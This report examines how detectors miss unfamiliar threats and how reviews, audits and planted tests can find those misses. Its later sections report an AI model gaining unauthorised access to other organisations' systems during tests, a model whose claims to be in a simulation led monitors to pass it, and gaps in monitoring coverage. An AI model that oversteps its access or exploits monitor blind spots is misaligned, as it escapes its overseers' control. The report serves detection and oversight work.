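Reasoning about purpose fails when harmless programs and attacks use the same methods. More than 60% of the experts in the malware study misclassified a small tool that the researchers had written to open websites with keyboard shortcuts. The tool intercepted keystrokes, as spyware does. More than 60% also misclassified a video game component and a virus that infects other files.

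### How much review can recover

For analysts who see only alerts and referrals, the share of the detector's misses that they recover is

share recovered = share of misses referred × share of referred threats recognised

If the detector refers 5% of its misses to analysts and they recognise 80% of those, review recovers 4% of the misses. Perfect analysts would recover 5%. The table applies the same 80% recognition rate to the two detectors compared earlier, each of which failed to alert on 600 of 1,000 unseen threats.

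| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses referred | 480 | 30 |
| Recognised by analysts | 384 | 24 |
| Share of misses recovered | 64% | 4% |

Training the analysts can therefore help very little with Detector B. Its developer has to ensure that the analysts see more of the threats the detector misses.

Analysts can also make detection worse by dismissing genuine alerts. If d is the detection rate, c the share of genuine alerts that analysts confirm, r the share of misses referred and a the share of those that analysts recognise, then

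detection after review = d × c + (1 − d) × r × a

Detector B catches 40% of the unseen threats by itself. If analysts confirm 90% of its genuine alerts, detection after review is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.80, or 38.4%. For every 1,000 unseen threats, the analysts lose 40 by dismissing alerts and recover 24 through referrals.

There is usually far too much material for analysts to remove this limit by reading everything. Aonzo and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical antivirus company receives more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day. The experts in their study took about 87 seconds per file, so reading them all would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts every day. Analysts can find some of the threats that detectors silently miss through threat hunting, which means searching traffic that raised no alert, and through reports from outsiders.

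### People and detectors on the same threats

Airport screeners inspect an X-ray image of each bag whether or not the explosives detector raises an alarm. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on simulated X-ray images of bags. A simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided how to respond. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a research centre that took part in the study, describes the three versions of the detector.

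| Detector setting | Explosives flagged by the detector alone | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs in all three settings, even when the detector flagged only 21% of explosives. They did worse on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. With the current equipment, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so screeners and detector together caught fewer than the detector would have alone.

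In a later experiment, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*) analysed results from 99 screeners working with a detector that flagged 75% of bombs. The screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. This implies that they found at least roughly 60% of the bombs the detector missed, even if they accepted every correct alarm.

These screeners had trained on images of bombs, so the experiments show that people can catch a type of threat they know when the detector misses it. The experiments are weaker evidence that people would recognise a threat that was new to both them and the detector.

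The malware study has the same limitation. One of its files was a compressed version of zbot, a known spying program, and the researchers had reset the antivirus results to show no detections. Of the participants who checked those results, all 28 experts and 49 of 61 novices still recognised the file as malware. But this finding comes from one file in a known family, and the researchers had made sure that every report contained enough evidence for a correct answer.

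Participants started with a blank report and used points to open each kind of evidence. The 38 experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 files correctly, and the 72 novices 13.7. Aonzo and colleagues also trained two machine-learning models, which did about as well as an average expert when they had all the evidence. When the models received only the evidence that experts had chosen, they did worse than random guessing. Some of this drop may have come from the incomplete records, which the models may not have been trained to handle. But the experts and models also used different evidence. Experts looked mostly at what a program did when it ran, while the models relied heavily on the contents of the file. The models' most important feature was the list of embedded resources, such as icons and menus, which people almost never opened. Each could therefore catch threats that the other misses.

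Studies of deepfakes also find that people and detectors make different mistakes. *Deepfake detection: humans vs. machines* (2020) found that algorithms trained on other collections of videos struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that whether people or a detector did better depended on the material. On still images of faces, the detector was right 97% of the time and students 49%. The students did better on videos from a collection that the detector had not trained on.

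| Judge of the videos | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (FaceForensics) | 83% | 86% | 49% |
| Students | 50% | 25% | 63% |

The detector caught more fakes because it flagged nearly everything. If its users discarded alerts at random until it flagged 25% of real videos, the same share as the students, the remaining alerts would catch about 24% of the fakes. Although the study is recent, its video detectors are several years old, and so is the contest-winning detector in the study by Groh and colleagues. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether people can outperform current detectors.

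### Accepting the wrong verdict and dismissing the right one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Groh and colleagues measured it by asking participants for an answer, showing them the model's estimate, and letting them revise their answer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Videos | Model alone | People before seeing the estimate | People afterwards |
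|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary videos | 80% | 66% | 73% |
| Kim Jong-un deepfake | Wrong (2% likely to be fake) | 56% | 34% |
| Vladimir Putin deepfake | Wrong (8% likely to be fake) | 70% | 55% |

The model's estimates helped people judge ordinary videos, but lowered their accuracy on the two unusual fakes by 22 and 15 percentage points. Two videos are too few to give a general figure for automation bias, and no control group reconsidered its answers without seeing an estimate. Still, the drops were large and occurred on a kind of fake that the model had not trained on. A detector that confidently labels a threat harmless can therefore both let it through and persuade a suspicious person that it is safe.

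The opposite error is the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones. In the airport study, screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, so they dismissed many genuine alarms for explosives. When fewer than half of the alarms are correct, CASRA recommends clearly instructing screeners to send every flagged bag for a second search.

However, the screeners acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones and cleared most of the false alarms. As a result, they wrongly rejected harmless bags at a similar rate in all three settings, although the detector's false-positive rate ranged from 5% to 20%. Clearing false alarms is a good reason to employ reviewers, even if they catch few of the threats the detector misses.

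An alarm in the wrong place can also distract people from a threat elsewhere. When Huegli and colleagues had their detector mark a harmless object in bags that contained a knife or a gun, knife detection differed by about 8% between conditions. The differences were smaller for guns, which are easier to see.

### Threats that people rarely see

People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who has opened hundreds of harmless items may expect the next one to be harmless too. Most experiments on human detection remove this difficulty by including many threats.

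| Experiment | Threats as a share of test items |
|---|---|
| Aonzo and colleagues, malware | 55% |
| Groh and colleagues, ordinary videos | 50% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, images and videos | 50% |
| Mai and colleagues, single speech clips | 49% |
| Huegli and colleagues, baggage | 24% |

At airports, prohibited items appear in only about 2% to 4% of X-ray images, and most of them are there because software inserts recorded images of weapons into images of real passengers' bags. This keeps screeners used to finding threats and lets managers measure how many they catch. Huegli and colleagues expect that screeners would miss more threats at realistic threat rates than in their experiment, and that misplaced alarms would do more harm. They tested only one rate, so they couldn't measure how much detection would drop.

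The effect may not be equally strong in every task. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and did not find a statistically significant effect of the share of fabricated speeches. Judging whether a politician gave a speech is a different task from searching a cluttered X-ray image, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

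Whether people expect a threat may affect how well they detect it, separately from how common it is. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who had not been told to look for deepfakes classified videos with 51% accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, participants knew that half of the videos were fake, and their accuracy was 66%. These were separate studies with different participants, so other differences between them could explain some of the 15-point gap.

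If threats were rare, analysts would recognise a smaller share of those referred to them, which would lower the recovery figures above. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the number recovered would fall from 384 to 288 for Detector A and from 24 to 18 for Detector B. An organisation that used an 80% rate from a test in which threats were common would overestimate both numbers.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

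Adding a person to a detector, or a detector to a person, doesn't reliably produce something better than both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which, apart from a small-sample correction, is

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better partner) / standard deviation of the scores

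A negative g means the combination did worse than its better partner alone. The overall g was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an analysis of experiments with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons), but again worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, from 171). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's scores. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the human checks on their work were small. The analysis also excludes simple classifiers, so it doesn't cover most of the threat detectors discussed here.

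In the 2024 review, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A detector may well perform worse than people on an unfamiliar threat, which suggests that adding people should help.

The videos of Kim and Putin show how this can go wrong. People judged both videos better than the model did, but seeing the model's estimate made their judgments worse. Users have good reason to trust a model that is usually right, and they can't tell from a confident estimate that a particular case is an exception. Averaging many people's answers may help. In the study by Groh and colleagues, the average answer of participants who had seen the model's estimates outperformed both the model and the unaided average on the 50 ordinary videos. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) also notes that crowds informed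 by a model can outperform either the crowd or the model alone. But few organisations can ask many people about every suspicious file.

Dividing the work may be more practical. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't establish cause and effect. For threat detection, a system worth testing would have analysts examine the evidence the detector can't use and record their own verdict before seeing the detector's.

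### Fast response and the discovery of new threats

Joe Slowik, director of cybersecurity alerting strategy at Dataminr, argues that people are too slow to drive the response to current attacks. He told the Infosecurity Europe conference on 2 June 2026 that organisations relying only on people were "doomed to fail", according to Infosecurity Magazine. His example was React2Shell, a software vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours of learning about it. A security team without AI might need days to write a report on how to respond, whereas AI agents could quickly gather what was known about the flaw and which parts of the network were exposed.

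Slowik's argument about speed is convincing for attacks that finish before anyone has opened the alert. If an attacker needs two hours to copy a database and the review queue is six hours long, even a perfect analyst will be too late. However, he supports the argument with examples rather than a controlled comparison, and he works for a company that sells automated alerts. He also expects people to keep making decisions, with AI helping them to keep up.

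Some evidence suggests that AI can do parts of the analyst's job. The two models in the malware study matched an average expert, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on decision tasks. Those decision tasks come from many fields, so the second result doesn't show how well a language model would investigate an intrusion or recognise a new type of attack.

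Responding quickly to a known threat also differs from discovering a new one. The React2Shell example begins after somebody has identified the vulnerability. A language model that reviewed Detector B's referrals in seconds would still receive only 5% of the detector's misses, so it could recover no more of them than a perfect human analyst could.

A cheap automated reviewer could help with discovery if it let the organisation examine many more items. To recover 40% of Detector B's misses with a reviewer that recognises 80% of the misses it sees, the organisation's referrals would have to include half of all the misses instead of 5%. Suppose this meant also reviewing 40% of all harmless items, which is 400,000 a day if there are one million. People could not read that many, but software might. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would still have to handle 4,000 false alarms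 a day.

An analyst who recognises a new threat too late to stop the first attack can still label it, which helps stop the next one. A test should therefore record how long it took to contain each attack and, for each threat type, how long anyone took to recognise that it was new.

### A test with three arms

To find out what analysts contribute, a tester can run the same items through three arms:

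- The detector alone, with its alerts counted as detections and nobody reading its referrals.
- Analysts alone, with the original evidence and their usual tools but no scores, alerts or referrals.
- Both together, with analysts reviewing the detector's alerts and referrals as they would at work.

The tester trains the detector without the chosen threat type and fixes its thresholds before the test. The tester then randomly assigns analysts to the second and third arms, so that nobody sees the same item twice. If the analysts already know the threat, as any security analyst knows port scans, the test shows only whether they can catch familiar threats that the detector misses. To test whether they can discover new threats, the tester needs attacks that are unfamiliar to the analysts too, such as newly commissioned ones.

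In this invented example, the test contains 50,000 items, of which 100 are unseen threats. The detector detects and refers threats at the same rates as Detector B, raises false alerts on 1% of harmless items, and refers another 2%.

| Arm | Unseen threats caught | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 40 | 499 | None |
| Analysts alone | 55 | 400 | 417 hours |
| Both together | 38 | 50 | 128 hours |

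The analysts working alone spend 30 seconds on each of the 50,000 items. Those working with the detector spend five minutes on each of its 1,540 alerts and referrals. They confirm 36 of the 40 genuine alerts and recognise two of the three referred threats.

| Comparison | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone with detector alone | Whether people can recognise more of these threats than the detector |
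| Both together with detector alone | Whether review adds detections or removes false alarms |
| Both together with analysts alone | Whether the detector helps analysts or keeps threats from them |
| Both together with the better single arm | Whether the combination is better than using only one |

In this example, analysts can recognise more than half of the threats, but the detector lets 57 of the 100 through without referring them to an analyst. The developer should therefore improve how the detector refers cases before paying for more analyst training. Human review still removes about 90% of the false alarms while keeping detection about the same.

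With 100 threats, each detection rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test can distinguish 55% from 38%, but not 40% from 38%. The margin would be wider if a few analysts made most of the judgements, since one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. The tester also has to repeat the test with other threat types before drawing conclusions about new threats in general.

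The third comparison combines two effects, because the detector both decides which items analysts see and influences how they judge them. To measure the second effect, automation bias, on its own, the tester can hide the detector's verdict on a random half of the items in the combined arm. That sample should include some threats that the detector passed as harmless, which the tester adds to the queue and counts separately.

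Unseen threats are also rarer when analysts work alone, at 0.2% of what they see, than in the combined arm's queue, at 2.8% (43 of 1,540). The detector may therefore make the threats it passes on easier to recognise, because analysts meet them more often. The tester should insert the threats into ordinary work without telling the analysts when they will appear or how many there are.

In many organisations, the real rate of threats is far below 0.2%, and a test at that rate would take more analyst time than anyone could spare. The tester can instead run the analysts-alone arm at two rates, such as 5% and 0.2%, using the same threats with different groups of analysts. If analysts catch 75% of the threats at the higher rate and 55% at the lower one, the low-prevalence effect has reduced the share caught by 20 percentage points, and the reduction may be larger at the real rate.

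The same design can test a language model as a reviewer. The tester gives the model the same items, tools and time limits as the analysts, and uses threats created after the model's training data were collected.

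## Finding silent misses after deployment

After deployment, new threats arrive without labels, so the operator has to find the misses among the items the detector passed. The metrics operators normally watch are little help in finding them.

### Why the usual figures stay steady

Most operators watch the number of alerts and their precision, the share that are genuine. Suppose a detector processes a million harmless items a day with a 1% false-positive rate. It also receives 500 threats a day of known types and catches 95% of them. Then 300 threats a day of a new type begin to arrive, and it catches 2% of those.

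| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threats a day | 500 | 800 |
| Genuine alerts | 475 | 481 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |

The detection rate has fallen by 35 percentage points, but the operator sees only the alerts, and their precision has risen slightly. The daily number of false alerts would typically vary by about 100 by chance, so nobody would notice six extra alerts. If attackers switched from the old types to the new one, the number of genuine alerts would fall, and the operator might conclude that attacks had become rarer.

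Alerts can also stop because the detector is off. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers received nothing from them. An operator who looked only at alerts couldn't have distinguished this failure from a working detector that was missing a new type of threat.

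### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook already used AI to find videos likely to show suicidal or harmful acts and move them up its reviewers' queue. The following week, Facebook vice-president Rosen confirmed in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) that the video had not triggered the company's automatic detection systems.

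The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. None of those viewers reported it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide. This user had chosen another category, so the report went through a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

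Rosen gave two reasons why such a video was hard to detect. First, a classifier needed many thousands of examples of a particular kind of content, which Facebook had for nudity and terrorist propaganda but not for live footage of an attack. Second, livestreamed video games can look similar, and if the system flagged thousands of them, reviewers might miss a real attack.

The two reasons call for different fixes. Facebook could address the shortage of training data by collecting more examples of attacks, and the limited alert budget by finding measurements that better separate real footage from games. Rosen gave no scores for the video, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier gave it a low score or one just below the alert threshold. His explanation is plausible, but a held-out test would have been stronger evidence.

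Eight months later, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that Facebook was using videos from London's Metropolitan Police as training data. An engineering manager said the videos were valuable because terrorist attacks were so rare that few real examples existed.

Finding copies was a different task, because Facebook could compare uploads with a video it already had. Some people had edited the video to defeat the matching software, and others had filmed it playing on their screens. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions, and used the soundtrack to match some that its image software could not recognise. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. That means it blocked about 80% at upload, but the total of 1.5 million includes only the copies that Facebook found.

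### Auditing what passed

Anyone who saw the Christchurch video could recognise a shooting. A stolen database may have no such witness, so the operator has to look for misses without waiting for a report. In a random audit, people review a random sample of the items that the detector passed. If a share p of passed items are threats, the chance that a sample of n items contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

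To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed threat, the team must review a random sample of about 3/p of the items the detector passed, where p is the fraction of passed items that are threats. If one passed item in 10,000 is a threat, the team must review about 30,000 items. At 30 seconds each, that takes 250 hours.

If the audit finds nothing, the threat rate is probably below one in 10,000. With a million items a day, that still allows up to 100 daily misses. If the audit finds one threat, the best estimate is one in 30,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400.

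These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every threat they see. If they recognise 80%, the sample must grow to 37,500 items. If the threat looks harmless to reviewers too, they won't find it however large the sample is.

A team can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the passed items with high scores. Suppose a million passed items contain 100 threats, 50 of them among the 10,000 items with the highest scores. One in 200 of those items is a threat, so a random sample of 600 gives a 95% chance of including at least one. This would work well for finding port scans like those that Zaro's XGBoost model scored just below the threshold. But the team also needs to sample items with lower scores, because an audit of only high scores would miss the threats that the detector confidently passed. In this example, the other 50 threats are spread across 990,000 items, and the team would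 need to sample about 60,000 of them for the same chance of including one.

Uneven sampling can also leave gaps in unexpected places. Anthropic uses Claude models to check its internal AI traffic for harmful behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that these monitors read 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use software tools. According to the post, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

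At that rate, if ten incidents each consisted of one item, the chance of sampling any of them would be about 2%. An incident made up of 500 separately sampled actions would have a 63% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but a single action might look harmless to the monitor without the other 499.

### Using a model to audit a classifier

AI can make large audits much cheaper. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. The model then gives each cluster a title and description, so analysts can look for suspicious patterns without knowing them in advance. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

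To test Anthropic's safety classifiers, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to possible misses, while those with low ratings but many flags pointed to false alarms, such as discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

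The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have complied with Anthropic's rules, so these percentages aren't detection rates. Claude may also have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed.

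Clustering can reveal misuse that no single conversation would expose. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but investigators banned the accounts after finding that they were working together.

The audit depends on the model that rates the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treated its ratings as correct after finding them reliable in separate tests. If both the model and the classifiers rated a new kind of attack as harmless, their scores would agree and the cluster would not stand out. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so the researchers warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

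### Searches, reports and planted threats

Analysts can search for threats that raised no alert by starting with an idea of what an attacker might do. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program found this way, with core components dating from 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision calculations, and nobody had publicly documented it before.

According to the security blog HackingPassion, a researcher found it after noticing that several advanced state-sponsored programs contained a small scripting engine called Lua. He searched old malware collections for an earlier example and found a file uploaded in October 2016 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Almost none of those products had flagged the file. His search worked because the file contained Lua, like the malware he already knew, so it would have missed a program without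 Lua.

Reports from victims and other outsiders can reveal threats that analysts never thought to look for, but only if somebody recognises the threat and the operator acts on the report. In September 2024, a Facebook user posted an AI-manipulated video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. People reported it as a scam more than 50 times, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, left it up. The video received more than 600,000 views. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's decision to keep the video up and recommended giving reviewers better indicators of such fraud.

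Outside information may also come only after serious harm. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had a system for detecting banned users who returned. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI acknowledged that it had discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. Based on the dates in WTOP (2026), that account could have gone unnoticed for up to eight months. The system had missed someone evading a ban, which isn't the same as missing a new threat type.

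**Planted threats** are test items that staff send through the live system to check that it raises the right alerts. They are especially good for finding broken equipment. If Anthropic had sent one prohibited biology prompt through each contractor platform every day, it could have discovered on the first day that the classifiers were off. Planted threats can also test reviewers. If a team hides 50 threats in an audit sample and reviewers find 40, the team has some evidence that the reviewers recognise 80% of similar threats.

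Testers can only plant threats they have thought of. Someone who doesn't know the system's design may find more gaps. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities.

### An AI search that missed an incident

Once people know about a threat, they can search stored data for earlier examples. Anthropic did this in 2026 after learning that Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests in which it was supposed to be isolated. The company used an AI agent to help find the relevant records and scanned about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

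The AI search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic identified them in August while assembling files for METR, an outside investigator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. This was seven months after the incident, but probably only weeks after the search that should have found it.

The live cyber safeguards were switched off during these tests, as is standard for such evaluations, so the AI search was the detector that failed. The fourth incident was similar to the other three, so the search apparently failed because it covered too few places, not because the behaviour was of a new kind.

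Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than an unknown incident would be.

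AI reviewers can also accept an attacker's explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors caught every incident in the test except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this.

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it rescanned the contractor conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people sent during the eleven-month gap and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

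Reviewers would need a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The deliberate tests could also serve as planted threats if Anthropic compared the number that Sonnet 5 flagged with the number that testers sent.

Rescanning is possible only if the data still exist. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. A 30-day window would help with a two-week campaign, but not with tracing a threat that nobody recognises for seven months.

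### Estimating the misses nobody found

If two separate channels have found threats, their overlap can help estimate how many remain. Suppose analysts have found 40 missed threats and users have reported 30, with 12 threats found by both. The analysts therefore found 12 of the 30 reported threats, or 40%. If they were just as likely to find threats that nobody had reported, their 40 finds represent 40% of the total:

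total = (found by analysts × reported by users) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two channels found 58 different threats, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Because the channels had only 12 threats in common, chance has a large effect on the estimate, and an approximate 95% interval for the total number of threats, found or not, runs from 65 to 130.

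The estimate also depends on the channels being independent. If analysts and users are both more likely to notice conspicuous threats, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For example, with 24 threats in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 50.

Threats that neither channel can detect don't affect the calculation. If there were another 100 of these, the operator would still count 40, 30 and 12, and would estimate 100 when the true total was 200. This is a serious problem for unseen threat types, because whatever makes the detector classify them as harmless may also make them look harmless to people. The estimate is therefore best treated as a probable minimum.

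The estimate can also be too high. If analysts mostly search network traffic while users mostly report emails, few threats will appear in both lists. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 300. The overlap also shrinks if analysts skip threats that users have already reported, so the operator should record every find in each channel, including threats the other channel has already found.

The channels are more likely to be independent if one of them is a random audit, because conspicuous threats are no more likely than others to enter the sample. Reviewers may still recognise conspicuous threats more easily. The main obstacle is the amount of review needed. If one in 10,000 items the detector passed is a threat, a team would have to review about 300,000 items to find 30.

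### Repairing the detector

When someone finds a new threat type, the team should label the first examples, search stored data for more, and run them all through the existing detector before retraining it. This is a rare chance to check whether held-out tests predicted the detection rate on a threat that really was new. The examples must include any that raised alerts, even under another label, because a collection of only misses would give a detection rate of zero.

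The team then retrains the detector on some of the new examples and keeps the others for testing. It resets the threshold and repeats every held-out test, because adding examples of one family can lower detection of others, as it did with the jailbreak detector MTK. The team also adds the new type to the list of families to hold out.

A separate rule or classifier can provide protection sooner. After discovering one cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier for that activity and added another method for finding similar cases. According to its threat intelligence page, investigators learn of misuse from detection tools, staff, partners and public sources, then use what they find to improve the classifiers.

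The team should record how long each stage takes. Here is an invented example:

| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| Earliest example in stored data | 0 |
| A customer reports an attack | 41 |
| Analysts confirm that the type is new | 43 |
| A temporary rule begins to block it | 45 |
| The retrained detector passes its tests and enters service | 62 |

The threat went unnoticed for 41 days, and the detector took 62 days to cover it. If the company had kept only 30 days of data, the earliest example available on day 41 would have been from day 11. The threat would then have seemed to go unnoticed for only 30 days, so the report should also state how far back the records go.

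A detector that has been repaired to catch a threat may still miss later variants of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A team facing such an attacker has to keep testing the detector on new variants after the first repair.

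### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can include only threats that somebody found, and publishers usually include only some of those. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. Other developers can learn about new methods from such cases, but they can't use them to estimate what share of misuse the company's classifiers catch, because the report leaves out the threats nobody found and most of the routine ones.

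The way investigators classify incidents can also hide novelty, because an attack can fit an existing framework even when its most important feature is new. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity to an existing framework of attack methods, and every observation fitted one of its categories. But the framework had no categories specifically for the behaviours that distinguished the highest-risk attackers.

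Reports also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose investigators have found six of ten attacks, after 2, 5, 10, 30, 60 and 200 days. The median delay for those six is 20 days. If the other four are still undiscovered after a year, the median for all ten is 130 days, but investigators can't calculate it because they don't know about those four.

The number of incidents a company reports is also a poor measure of how well its detectors work, because a company that searches more thoroughly will find more misses. A company that had never checked its contractor platforms, for example, would not have reported the gap that Anthropic found in its biological safeguards. After finding it, Anthropic concluded that other problems of the same kind were more likely to exist than it had thought.
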